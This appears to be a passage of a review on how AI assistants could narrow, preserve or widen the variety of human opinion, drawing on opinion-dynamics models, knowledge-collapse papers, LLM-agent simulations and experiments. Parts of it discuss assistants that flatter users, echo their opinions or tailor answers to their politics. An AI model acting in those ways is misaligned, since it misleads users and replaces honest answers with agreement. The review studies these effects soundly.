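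The model's result also depends on users treating the assistant as independent evidence. Someone who knew how much of an answer repeated what users already believed could discount that part. Qiu and colleagues reply that developers treat ratings as if the assistant had not influenced them, and that users often see an assistant as an objective third party. Both claims are plausible, but the result also depends on how large these mistakes are. The researchers note that the model leaves out two forces that work against lock-in, namely fact-checking and abilities that language models acquire from sources other than people.

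The assumption that is hardest to apply to values is that there is a true number μ. Everyone in the model measures the same μ, so they would come to agree even without an assistant. Above the threshold, they agree on an error. The model is therefore about whether evidence can still correct a shared belief, and we can learn little from it about whether people become more alike. That is the right thing to study for a question such as how many patients regret asking for help to die. But on whether doctors *should* help, a nurse's and a disability campaigner's experiences may always point to different answers, and the model doesn't allow for such a difference. Double-counting could still make people overconfident in their values, but without a true answer it is unclear what error they would be locked into.

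### An assistant that mirrors each user

Opinions can lock in to an error only if there is a correct answer, but they can become less varied even on questions that have none. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) keeps the innate opinions of the Friedkin–Johnsen model and adds a platform that predicts what each person thinks and shows them content that matches. In the paper's central case, the predictions are perfectly accurate. Such a platform has no position of its own and doesn't push people towards each other's opinions, so one might expect it to leave the variety of opinion unchanged.

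In each period, people first mix their innate opinion with the platform's prediction, which gets a weight β (the platform susceptibility). They then talk to their peers, with a peer susceptibility α, until opinions settle. Finally, the platform records the opinions they now express and uses them as its next predictions.

Suppose everyone hears the population average of 0.5 and α is 0.3. Someone with an innate opinion of 0.8 ends the first period at 0.71, as they would without a platform. The platform then shows them content that fits 0.71. If β is 0.5, they start the second period at 0.755, halfway between 0.71 and their innate opinion, and their peers pull them to about 0.68. Their opinion keeps falling until it settles at 0.66, because each period the platform shows them content that fits an opinion their peers have already moved towards the average.

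Under this uniform mixing, the final spread as a share of the innate spread is

(1 − β)(1 − α) / [1 − β(1 − α)]

The table applies the formula with α = 0.3. Its last column shows the spread if a shared source with a fixed position had the same share in people's final opinions, and their convictions had a correspondingly smaller share.

| Platform susceptibility β | Spread with a perfect mirror | Where innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 end | Spread with a fixed shared source |
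|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.07 |

A mirror therefore preserves more variety than a shared answer does, but less than having no platform would. The average opinion does not change. Wu and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 1, the population approaches consensus on any connected network, provided everyone gives some weight to peers and some to the opinion they start each period with.

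The large effects require a large β. At 0.9, the platform's picture of a person counts nine times as much as their innate opinion, which is more plausible for opinions about restaurants than about euthanasia. At 0.1, the spread falls only from 0.70 to 0.68. The spread would also return to 0.70 if people stopped using the platform, so their opinions become more alike but are not locked in.

Real platforms don't know everyone's opinion, so Wu and colleagues consider one that observes only some people and predicts that everyone else holds their average opinion. The retired farmer might never discuss politics and might ignore his neighbours when they do. But if one observed user's innate opinion changes, the average changes, and so does the content the platform shows him. That user has then affected what the farmer sees without any contact between them, which ordinary network models rule out.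 If everyone relied fully on the platform, the population would reach consensus even though some members never listened to a peer.

Peers can also carry the platform's influence to people who don't use it. A further result covers a platform that shows one person a fixed opinion and mirrors everyone else's opinions back to them. That person's peers shift, the platform mirrors the shift back to them, and they pass it on. The more everyone else depends on the platform, the further a non-user's opinion moves. An estimate of the platform's influence that ignored retraining would therefore be too low.

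The researchers tested these results in simulations on a connected group of 2,163 members of Pokec, a Slovak social network. They took each member's innate opinion from what they had written about smoking in their profile. On average, simulated people gave the platform a weight of 0.9 and their peers 0.1, and the platform observed 80% of them. Over 30 rounds of retraining, the variance of opinion fell to roughly zero, both when the platform predicted everyone perfectly and when it had to estimate the unobserved 20% from the rest, using a simple average, a linear regression or a small neural network. At those average settings, the uniform-mixing formula would leave users of a perfectly predicting platform with 47% of their innate spread, so the near-zero variance is probably partly due to opinions that were close together from the start. The network and the views on smoking are real, but the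 researchers assumed how people respond to the platform.

### Retraining and writing style

A third model separates the effect of sharing an assistant from the effect of retraining it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) represents writing style as the relative frequency of features such as particular words and constructions. Each writer has a fixed preferred style and, in the long run, writes in a mixture of that style and the assistant's. Conformity, c below, is the assistant's share of the mixture.

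The assistant comes in three forms. In the first, all authors use the same assistant, which has a fixed style. In the second, they also share one assistant, but its developers keep retraining it on the authors' output. In the third, each author has a personalized assistant that learns partly from that author's text and partly from everyone's.

Suppose one author prefers a feature at a frequency of 10%, another prefers it at 50%, and both have a conformity of 0.5. The formulas in the paper then give these long-run frequencies:

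| Assistant | Author who prefers 10% | Author who prefers 50% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| Shared, fixed at 40% | 25% | 45% | 20 |
| Shared, retrained on both authors | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Personalized, two thirds from own text | 15% | 45% | 30 |
| Personalized, own text only | 10% | 50% | 40 |

Retraining moves the shared norm from 40% to the authors' own average of 30%, but the gap between the authors is the same as it would be without retraining. When everyone conforms equally, any shared assistant shrinks differences to 1 − c of their original size, whether or not it is retrained. Personalized assistants shrink them less, to (1 − c)/(1 − ρc) of their original size, where ρ is the fraction of an assistant's new training text that comes from the author who uses it. At ρ = 1, each assistant learns only from that author, and nobody's style changes.

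The author who takes least from the shared assistant has the most influence on it, because that author's text stays closest to their own fixed preference and keeps pulling the training data toward it. If the first author gives the assistant a weight of only 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8, the retrained norm settles at 18% instead of 30%. Applied to opinions, the same arithmetic would favour the most firmly held views over the most common ones.

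Thejaswi and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 authors and ten features. Diversity, measured as the average statistical distance between two authors' styles, rose from about 0.057 when the training text had no personal component to 0.171 when each assistant learned only from its own user. In their main simulation, retraining the shared assistant led to less diversity than keeping it fixed, partly because the simulated authors differed in how much they conformed.

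Writers might choose how much to conform. In an extension of the model with a fixed assistant, they gain from being easy to read (a benefit b), lose by departing from their preferred style (a penalty k), and gain from being distinguishable from others (a value θ). A writer who moves towards the norm also makes everyone else less distinctive, but has no reason to take that into account. The "price of monoculture" is the diversity that would be best for the group as a whole, divided by the diversity that results when everyone chooses for themselves.

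With b = 2, k = 1 and θ = 1, each writer moves halfway to the assistant's style, although the group would be best off if nobody conformed at all. Squared differences between writers are then a quarter of what they should be, so the price is 4. If nobody values distinctiveness (θ = 0), the price is 1 and convergence is useful standardization. The price has no upper limit, because it grows as distinctiveness matters more relative to the loss from abandoning one's own style. These exact results assume quadratic payoffs and writers whose quirks are unrelated. Whether the argument extends to moral opinions depends on whether people benefit from disagreement around them, as they do when a dissenter spots a mistake.

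### Why the models disagree about personalization

When an assistant learns only from its own user, Thejaswi and colleagues find that nothing changes, whereas opinions draw together in the model by Wu and colleagues. Most of this difference arises because the writing model has no peer influence. If α is zero in the mirror formula, the spread stays at 100% of its innate value for any β below 1, which matches the writing model's result. If writers also picked up habits from one another, a personal assistant would learn those habits and feed them back, and styles would converge. In both models, a mirror reduces variety only by weakening people's resistance to an influence that already exists. Where peers mainly belong to one's own group, a mirror would make each group more uniform but narrow the gap between groups much less.

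The other important assumption is that preferences are fixed. This is why a shared assistant in the writing model leaves a stable amount of diversity instead of gradually eliminating it. Suppose instead that each period's style became the preferred style of the next, with a conformity of 0.2. After ten periods, a shared assistant would leave 11% of the original differences, a personalized one that drew two thirds of its new training text from its user would leave 45%, and one that learned only from its user would leave all of them. Wu and colleagues also keep innate opinions fixed, but those opinions lose their influence as β approaches 1.

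If people's preferences are fixed, removing the assistant restores their old differences, so strict lock-in cannot occur. Of the three models, only the one by Qiu and colleagues lets beliefs become harder to correct over time, but it has no lasting differences between people. A model of value lock-in would need both lasting differences and beliefs that can become harder to change.

### Simulations with language models in place of people

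Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words instead of numbers. They gave each of 100 agents an opinion from a Reddit debating forum and ran all the agents on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. In every round the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that the instructions presented as an expert. The authority read and summarized the agents' statements, which were supposed to be its only knowledge of the topic. The agents then revised their opinions according to a set level of trust.

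The four topics were whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. Another model placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg they started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9. All eight runs ended at similar extremes, including runs with different starting opinions.

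Averaging cannot explain a move from 0.5 to 0.9, and neither can double-counting by itself, because both combine opinions that were there at the start. One possible explanation, which Qiu and colleagues mention, is that language models favour popular beliefs, so a small majority could grow. But the agents may also have drifted towards the answer GPT-4.1 nano already prefers, in which case the result is better evidence about that model than about people.

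There is good evidence that similar models drift this way. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents debate 12 statements, on subjects from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. They assigned each agent a starting opinion on a five-point scale and measured its opinion again after each of five rounds. Most pairs quickly moved towards a particular point for each topic, often close to the answer the model gave without an assigned opinion. In all six models, this pull explained more of the movement than any other single factor. Retraining one model on climate messages from Telegram, including false ones, shifted the point accordingly.

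In the two more capable models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's opinion tended to have a larger effect than the pull of the model's default. These two models also changed their opinions least overall, so the other agent's effect looks large partly because the pull of the default is small.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models revise their confidence in a statement after hearing another agent's view. He used 73,080 of these exchanges to derive an updating rule for each model, then applied the rules to simulated populations of 10,000. The pattern of contacts between agents had almost no effect on the results. For three of the models, the population's starting average confidence also had almost no effect on its final average. With two of these, populations that started at 0.3 and 0.7 ended at the same level. The starting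 average mattered to varying degrees for the other five models. Populations of four models became confident in popular falsehoods, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory.

These agents also departed from patterns that people seem to follow more closely. When an agent heard a view that clearly differed from its own, it moved away from that view in 5% to 24% of exchanges, depending on the model. Takács and colleagues found little sign of this in people. Changing only the wording of the messages, such as from neutral to assertive, sometimes moved a population's final average by more than half the scale.

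The largest model in that study had nine billion parameters, and neither study tested GPT-4.1 nano or today's leading systems. The drift therefore remains an unproven rival explanation for the result of Qiu and colleagues. Two further runs could help decide between the drift and the feedback loop. One would have the agents revise their opinions just as often without consulting an authority, and the other would reverse the starting majority. If the agents still ended near 0.9 on Ginsburg in both, the feedback loop would not be the cause. Qiu and colleagues call for experiments with people and more realistic simulations, and they have looked for signs of the loop in records of real ChatGPT conversations.

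### Knowledge collapse

The loop could also narrow opinion without persuading anyone, by changing what people come across. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) starts from the tendency of language models to give answers near the centre of their training data. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans. For example, an assistant might give the nurse the usual arguments about choice and safeguards and rarely mention the Jain tradition of fasting to death. If people then write only about the usual arguments, less common ideas become even rarer in the next round of training text.

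This differs from model collapse, in which models degrade because developers train them on the output of earlier models. People, unlike models, can choose to look for other sources of information. In Peterson's simulation, members of a community choose between a traditional method, which samples the full range of knowledge, and a cheaper AI-assisted one, which samples more heavily from the centre. Public beliefs ended 2.3 times further from the truth when AI-generated content had a 20% discount than when it had none.

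The figure comes from a simulation's default settings, not from data, and it measures accuracy rather than variety of opinion. The direction of the effect depends on whether people know what they are missing. If they recognize the value of rare knowledge, some will make the effort to find it and keep it in circulation, but if they have seen only common knowledge for long enough, they may conclude that the rest is worth little. Peterson also notes that such worries are old. In the twelfth century, the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te complained that the spread of books had led people to stop memorizing and comparing texts, so errors kept being repeated.

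Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the effort people put into learning. A person who works out a problem learns about their own situation and adds a little to the community's general knowledge. Good decisions need both kinds of knowledge. An AI agent that gives good advice on the person's situation removes the reason to make the effort, so people add less to the general knowledge. A summary by MIT's Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), describes the worst case as the gradual disappearance of society's useful general knowledge.

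*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) places the collapse of knowledge in such a model at a critical level of AI accuracy. That level depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI accuracy, how fast general knowledge loses its value and how much people's own learning adds to it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consists of identical people with the same preferences, and that generations do not overlap, so the old cannot teach the young. The identical people are the bigger problem for studying the variety of values, because a model without disagreement can show a loss of knowledge but not a loss of variety.

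People could also keep checking the assistant. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox, in which copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself but need not leave a population better off, because copiers depend on someone else to do the learning. The simulated people can also learn from an AI system that tracks the population's average, and they can override it. Overrides keep independent information coming in, which doesn't happen in the double-counting loop.

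How often developers retrain matters too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add an assistant to the DeGroot model and train it repeatedly on the population's current beliefs. Everyone reaches consensus with or without the assistant, so they measure how far the consensus lies from the average of all the information people started with. In one case, the population has two groups whose members mostly talk among themselves. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, and contacts within a group are ten times as likely as contacts between groups, the majority has 78% of the influence on the consensus without any assistant, although it has 67% of the people and the information.

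Giving the minority more weight in the assistant's training data could correct this. When retraining is fast, however, practically no choice of weights improves the consensus across the whole range of segregation and AI use that the paper considers, because the assistant follows current beliefs so closely that it reproduces the majority's excess influence. When retraining is slow, some weights do improve the consensus across that range. If the majority in the example supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the assistant makes the consensus less accurate however fast it is retrained. Extra weight for the minority can also do harm. When both groups rely only lightly on the assistant, the extra weight overcorrects if the groups mix freely, helps at moderate levels of segregation, and does harm again when they barely talk to each other.

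## The view that a central assistant leaves groups apart or divides them further

A shared assistant can bring people's values closer together only if they listen to it and get the same answers. Suppose the nurse, who opposes assisted dying, tires of answers that lean towards "yes, with safeguards" and stops asking. The assistant then reaches only people who already half agree with its answers. Or suppose its developer wants to keep her as a user and lets the answers lean her way. The assistant then has millions of users but no longer gives them all the same answers. In either case, society may stay as divided as it was, and in some models it becomes more divided.

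### Listening only when the answer is close

Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, adds an assistant to the bounded-confidence model. The assistant, or "oracle", has no view of its own. It reports the average of everyone's opinions. After each round of the usual averaging, people mix in the oracle's opinion O with a weight b:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − b) × (average of opinions within ε of xᵢ) + b O(t)

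Rodrigo simulated 500 people with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1. When everyone always counted the oracle's opinion, they all ended with the same opinion, even if b was only 0.01. When people counted it only if it was within their threshold, they usually ended in separate groups.

The four people from the earlier example, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 with a threshold of 0.2, show why. The oracle's opinion is their average, 0.5. Without the oracle, they end as two pairs at 0.15 and 0.85. If all four give it a weight of 0.01, the gap of 0.7 between the pairs shrinks by 1% a round. After 125 rounds the gap drops below 0.2 and the pairs start to influence each other. One round later, all four are at 0.5. With a weight of 0.32, the gap drops below 0.2 after only four rounds. But if the threshold also applies to the oracle, nobody listens to it, because even the nearest people are 0.3 away, and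 the pairs stay at 0.15 and 0.85.

The contrast is this stark partly because nobody in the model has an innate opinion to return to, so any steady pull eventually determines where opinions settle. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which includes innate opinions, an assistant weight of 0.01 taken from people's own convictions would lower the spread only from 0.70 to 0.69 of its innate value if the peer weight is 0.3. Selective listening doesn't guarantee division, since some of Rodrigo's selective runs ended in full agreement, mostly when the threshold was wide and the oracle's weight was low.

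Rodrigo also gave some of the simulated people evidence about a true answer, which he set at 0.8. When everyone had this evidence, everyone reached 0.8, but a shared oracle could slow them down. With a weight of 0.01 on the evidence and 0.32 on the oracle, people first converged on the oracle's opinion and then moved slowly towards 0.8, because the oracle kept repeating what they already believed.

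When only some people had the evidence and there was no oracle, giving the evidence a high weight backfired because the informed moved to 0.8 so quickly that they lost touch with everyone else. An oracle that everyone consulted could reconnect the two groups. In one run, the whole population reached 0.8 even though only 5% of people had the evidence. Rodrigo expected an oracle that averaged only informed people to do better than one that averaged everybody. Its own opinion converged on the truth, but people ended up about as far from it as before. Whether people consulted the oracle when it disagreed with them mattered much more.

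A real assistant may lean one way instead of reporting the average. If its position were 0.7 in the four-person example, the two supporters would listen to it and settle there, while the two opponents would not listen. The gap between the groups would narrow from 0.7 to 0.55. If its position were 1.0, the end of the scale, the supporters would move there and the gap would widen to 0.85. So with selective listening, a source more extreme than its audience can push groups further apart without persuading any opponents.

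### Why a stronger source can win fewer people

Hegselmann found in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* that giving such a source more weight can win it fewer followers. He added a source that never changes its opinion to the bounded-confidence model and gave it the weight of anywhere from 1 to 50 ordinary people. The source could be a group of radicals or one charismatic leader, and he and Krause later extended the idea to any constant signal.

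Suppose the farmer is at 0.5, the student at 0.7 and the source at 0.9, with a threshold of 0.2. At first the student can hear both the farmer and the source, but the farmer can hear only the student. If the source counts as one person, the student stays at 0.7 in the first round because the other two pull equally in opposite directions, while the farmer moves up to 0.6. Both then move up. After four rounds the farmer is at 0.73, close enough to hear the source directly, and both end at 0.9.

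If the source counts as ten people, the student jumps to 0.85 in the first round. The farmer has reached only 0.6, which is now 0.25 away from the student, so the farmer hears nobody and stays at 0.6 permanently. Only the student could have drawn the farmer closer to the source, but the source's strong pull moved the student out of the farmer's range. Rodrigo's informed people moved out of the others' range in the same way.

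Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary people and a source whose opinion was fixed at 0.9. At some thresholds, the more weight the source had, the fewer people followed it. At others, nobody followed a source with little weight, everybody followed one with somewhat more, and fewer people followed one with more still. In a variant, people also averaged each other's thresholds, so contact with a source that never listens made them less open. The source then needed a more open-minded population to win everyone over.

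He ran each setting only once, starting from evenly spaced opinions, and warned that this regularity might hide something. Later simulations with random starting opinions and many repeats showed the same pattern. A more serious problem is that people may not have sharp thresholds at all. In the experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, the distance between two answers had little effect on whether people changed their answer. If attention declined gradually with distance instead of cutting off, the farmer would still listen to the student a little and would eventually follow.

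### A common message and separate cultures

The political scientist Robert Axelrod found a similarly surprising result in a model of culture he published in 1997. Each person has a list of features, such as language, religion or taste in music, and each feature can take one of q possible traits. People live on a grid and meet their neighbours. The probability that two neighbours interact equals the share of features on which they already agree, so neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. When two neighbours interact, one copies a trait from the other. With few possible traits the whole grid ends up with one culture, and with many it settles permanently into regions that have nothing in common.

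Shibanai and colleagues added mass media to this model and concluded that the media "would rather contribute to creating differences in the long run". *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2007) quotes that conclusion and tests it over a wider range of conditions. The media message is made up of the population's most common trait on each feature. It acts as an extra neighbour for all 2,500 people on the grid. Each person turns to it with probability B and to a real neighbour otherwise.

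With five features and ten possible traits per feature, the population became uniform when there was no message or a very weak one. When the message strength, B, was above a threshold, separate cultures survived. *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* reports the same kind of threshold for a message that never changes.

This is because people can copy the message only if they already share a trait with it. Someone with random traits has a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of sharing none of a fixed message's five traits. If people heard only the message, more than half of them could never respond to it, while the rest would come to match it completely. Conversation between neighbours normally connects these two groups, since a neighbour may share one trait with the message and another with the person next door. A strong message leaves less time for such conversations,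 and it makes the people who respond to it less like those who don't. *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) attributes the puzzle to the fact that contact between neighbours is what makes people alike, and people who interact only with the media end up more fragmented than people who also talk to each other.

Weak messages had the opposite effect in populations that would otherwise have stayed divided. With 30 traits per feature, the grid normally freezes into many cultures. An occasional message broke down some of the boundaries between them, and the number of cultures fell. It fell further when weak messages were tailored to each neighbourhood's majority than when everybody received the same one.

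But Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, found that even a vanishingly small media influence breaks up a uniform culture if the grid is large enough. A grid of 2,500 people may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

However, applying the mass-media result to assistants has a weakness, because the result depends on a large share of people having nothing in common with the source. If each feature had two possible traits instead of ten, only 3% of people would share none of a fixed message's five traits. The nurse and the assistant disagree about assisted dying, but they share a language and most everyday knowledge, and she has other reasons to consult it. The result about displacement seems more likely to apply to assistants. If hours with an assistant replace hours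 with people of other views, a society loses contacts that used to narrow its differences.

### Moving away from a distrusted source

So far, people who disagree with the source have ignored it. They might instead shift their views away from it, as in the repulsion models that *Polarization on Social Media* describes.

In the averaging model, a negative weight represents a group moving away from the assistant's position. The earlier example had two separate groups at 0.2 and 0.8 and an assistant at 0.7. When only the upper group listened, the gap narrowed from 0.6 to 0.58. If the lower group gives the assistant a weight of −0.1 instead of ignoring it, its average falls to about 0.12 and the gap widens to 0.66. A weight of about −0.03 is enough to cancel the narrowing.

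*Opinion dynamics with disagreement and modulated information* (Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which repulsion depends on how extreme the source is. An opinion is a set of probabilities over several options, such as five political parties. When two people meet, the probability that they agree rises with the overlap between their opinions. One of them then moves a small step towards the other if they agree, or a step away if they disagree. People respond to a message that never changes by the same rules.

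By the paper's overlap formula, someone who gives each of the five options a probability of 20% would disagree 55% of the time with a message that promotes a single option, and would drift away from it when they did. They would disagree only 12% of the time with a milder message that gives the options 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

In simulations with 300 people, messages that promoted one option increased the number of groups, and more exposure strengthened the effect. Mild messages reduced the number of groups and persuaded more people. When people's opinions started fairly close together, a message split 80–20 between two options persuaded everyone if they saw it very rarely, but fewer people as they saw it more often. A follow-up, *Cohesion, consensus and extreme information in opinion dynamics* (2013), again found that mild messages and slow exposure worked best.

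An assistant that sets out both sides and leans slightly toward one is closer to the mild message, so this model predicts that it would unite people, but would divide them if they came to see it as a campaigner.

Other models also include antagonism between people. In *What is a leader of opinion formation in bounded confidence models?*, Kurmyshev and Juárez (2013) found that a leader in a partly antagonistic society made the opposing groups more polarized. In *Opinion Dynamics with Backfire Effect and Biased Assimilation*, Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues (2019) combine repulsion with a tendency to adopt views similar to one's own, and show that this can lead to either polarization or consensus, depending on the conditions.

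Repulsion between people can even help a common message spread. *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics* (Vaz Martins, Pineda and Toral, 2010) simulates people who ignore any opinion more than 0.1 from their own, and an advertiser who repeats one message to everybody. When people only attracted each other, they formed tight groups, most of them out of the message's reach. When about 30% of the links between people were repulsive, the groups loosened, their members drifted within range of the message, and almost everyone could end up adopting it. The message itself never repelled anyone, so the result doesn't apply to an assistant that users dislike.

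There is little evidence for repulsion, as Takács and colleagues found in their experiments on influence between people. Unless more emerges, the models in this group are best read as warnings about what would happen if an assistant became a hated political symbol.

### An assistant that agrees with everyone

An assistant can also fail to unite people because it gives them different answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapts its answers to what it knows of a user's politics, and *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found the same for some newer models.

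To include this in the averaging model, let the assistant return a mixture of its own position v and the user's current opinion, with a share p for the user's:

xᵢ = (1 − a − b) sᵢ + a x̄ + b [(1 − p) v + p xᵢ]

Subtract the population average from both sides and collect the terms in xᵢ. The spread, as a share of its innate value, is then

(1 − a − b) / (1 − bp)

The model reduces to the fixed-source model at p = 0, and the assistant is a pure echo at p = 1. The table shows the effect of taking an assistant weight of 0.2 from different places. Without an assistant, the spread would be 0.70.

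| Where the assistant's weight comes from | No echo (p = 0) | Half echo (p = 0.5) | Pure echo (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Own convictions | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Both, in proportion | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

If people consult an assistant that echoes their opinions instead of asking a friend, their opinions end up further apart than they would without the assistant. For example, innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 end at 0.24 and 0.76 with the assistant, and at 0.29 and 0.71 without it. But if people consult it instead of relying on their own convictions, their opinions end up closer together.

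An assistant that purely echoes its user adds no opinion of its own, so only the balance between innate opinions and peers matters. Without an assistant, innate opinions outweigh peers by 0.7 to 0.3. If the echo displaces peers, the weights become 0.7 and 0.1, and people drift back towards their innate opinions. If it displaces innate opinions, the weights become 0.5 and 0.3, and peers count for relatively more, as they did with the perfectly predicting platform in the model by Wu and colleagues. If it takes from both in proportion, the balance and the spread of opinions stay the same.

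This kind of echo preserves differences but can't create them, since the spread of opinions never exceeds the spread of innate opinions. It doesn't divide people into camps either. If the population consists of two groups whose members hear only their own group, a pure echo that displaces peers leaves the gap between the groups unchanged and makes opinions within each group more varied.

An assistant would have to exaggerate users' opinions to push people further apart than their innate differences. In a population whose average opinion is 0.5, with the weights from the table's top row, it would have to return each opinion more than 50% further from the middle than the user expressed it.

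In models with stronger feedback, differences in opinion can grow. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a feed that matches each user's current opinion and so amplifies a small initial difference between two groups. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), flattery and agreement can give a single user two possible stable opinions, one of them delusional, with little in between. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) extends this kind of model to users who also talk to their neighbours. All three assume that feedback is strong enough to move users away from their initial opinions, and this assumption most needs testing.

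In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether chatting with an AI model pushes people who lean in opposite directions further apart. The study used 1,500 people and 30 tasks, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI model, or after a chat with one told to be more sycophantic. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% predicted that the ordinary model would push people further apart.

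Chatting with the model brought users' decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although the model offered more arguments for the user's side than against it. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, but users' decisions were still no further apart than those of people who had not chatted. Results for moral tasks did not differ significantly from those for other tasks.

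The formula gives the same ordering. Participants made their decisions without hearing from peers, so a is zero and the spread is (1 − b)/(1 − bp), which is below 1 for any partial echo and exactly 1 for a pure one. The chats evidently contained enough besides agreement to influence people. They also made decisions more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, so part of the convergence came from learning. But the experiment could not test the case in the table's top row, where the assistant replaces friends who would have disagreed. A short chat about each task also doesn't show what happens to someone who confides in an agreeable assistant for a year.

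### Do people screen an assistant by its politics?

Selective listening and repulsion both require people to notice which side an assistant is on and to hold it against the assistant, as readers do with newspapers. Assistants also have political leanings that people could notice. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that the default answers of every model it tested except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, although the lean varied by issue. But *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) cites evidence that people see AI sources as less biased than human ones and are more open to opposing views as a result.

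DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, tried to talk each of them out of it in three exchanges. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A further group also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, and read about his donations or remarks.

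Without any warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was also lower with the stronger warning, at 22% compared with 34% without any warning. A warning that AI systems can be biased, without naming a side, made no detectable difference, so people were reacting to the party named. Members of both parties reacted, as did weak partisans. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more.

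This discounting is far weaker than the cut-off in Rodrigo's selective runs, and on average people still moved towards the assistant's view. If only the group at 0.2 in the two-group example discounted the assistant's weight by 28%, the gap would narrow from 0.6 to 0.49 instead of 0.47, so suspicion of that size would barely slow convergence. Similarly, in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), fact-checking chatbots with different political leanings raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones among both liberals and conservatives.

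Two features of the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison probably make screening look weaker than it would be in daily life. The warning was a single message, whereas a politician or a favourite broadcaster can repeat the charge for years. Participants had also agreed to talk with ChatGPT, whereas people who distrust a newspaper mostly read a different one. Respondents who saw the stronger warning were 0.2 standard deviations less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. If they acted on that reluctance, the assistant would lose the users who matter most for opinions to converge, and an experiment that measures persuasion only among people who stay in the conversation would not detect that loss.

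## The view that some convergence is a gain

Most of the researchers discussed so far see it as a danger if opinions become less varied, but in early 2026 several commentators argued that some convergence would be welcome. They think social media have left people without a common picture of reality, and that assistants could partly restore one. They would count it as progress if the nurse and the student saw contradictory claims about assisted dying on social media but got the same figures from an assistant.

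### Media that unite and media that divide

In *Pro-social media*, the American journalist Dylan Matthews sorts communication technologies by whether they push people's pictures of reality apart or together. He says the printing press pushed them apart because readers could compare texts that no medieval monk had seen side by side and notice the contradictions. Social media do the same by giving every user a different feed. American network television pushed people's pictures of reality together. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed the news from one of three networks, which all relied on much the same official sources.

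Matthews groups assistants with television because they "behave basically the same way for everyone" until a user gives them context. The essay's main example is Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, people on the social network X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) reports that Grok said she had not, although Musk had claimed she had.

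In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that AI assistants are a "technocratising force" that shifts it back. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the essay at length. Williams reasons that AI companies make money from useful systems, and that partisan or false answers make a system less useful and expose its maker to lawsuits. He also argues that assistants can answer each person's doubts without getting tired. In a passage that the news site Hvylya quotes, he adds that they do this without the condescension people often sense in human experts.

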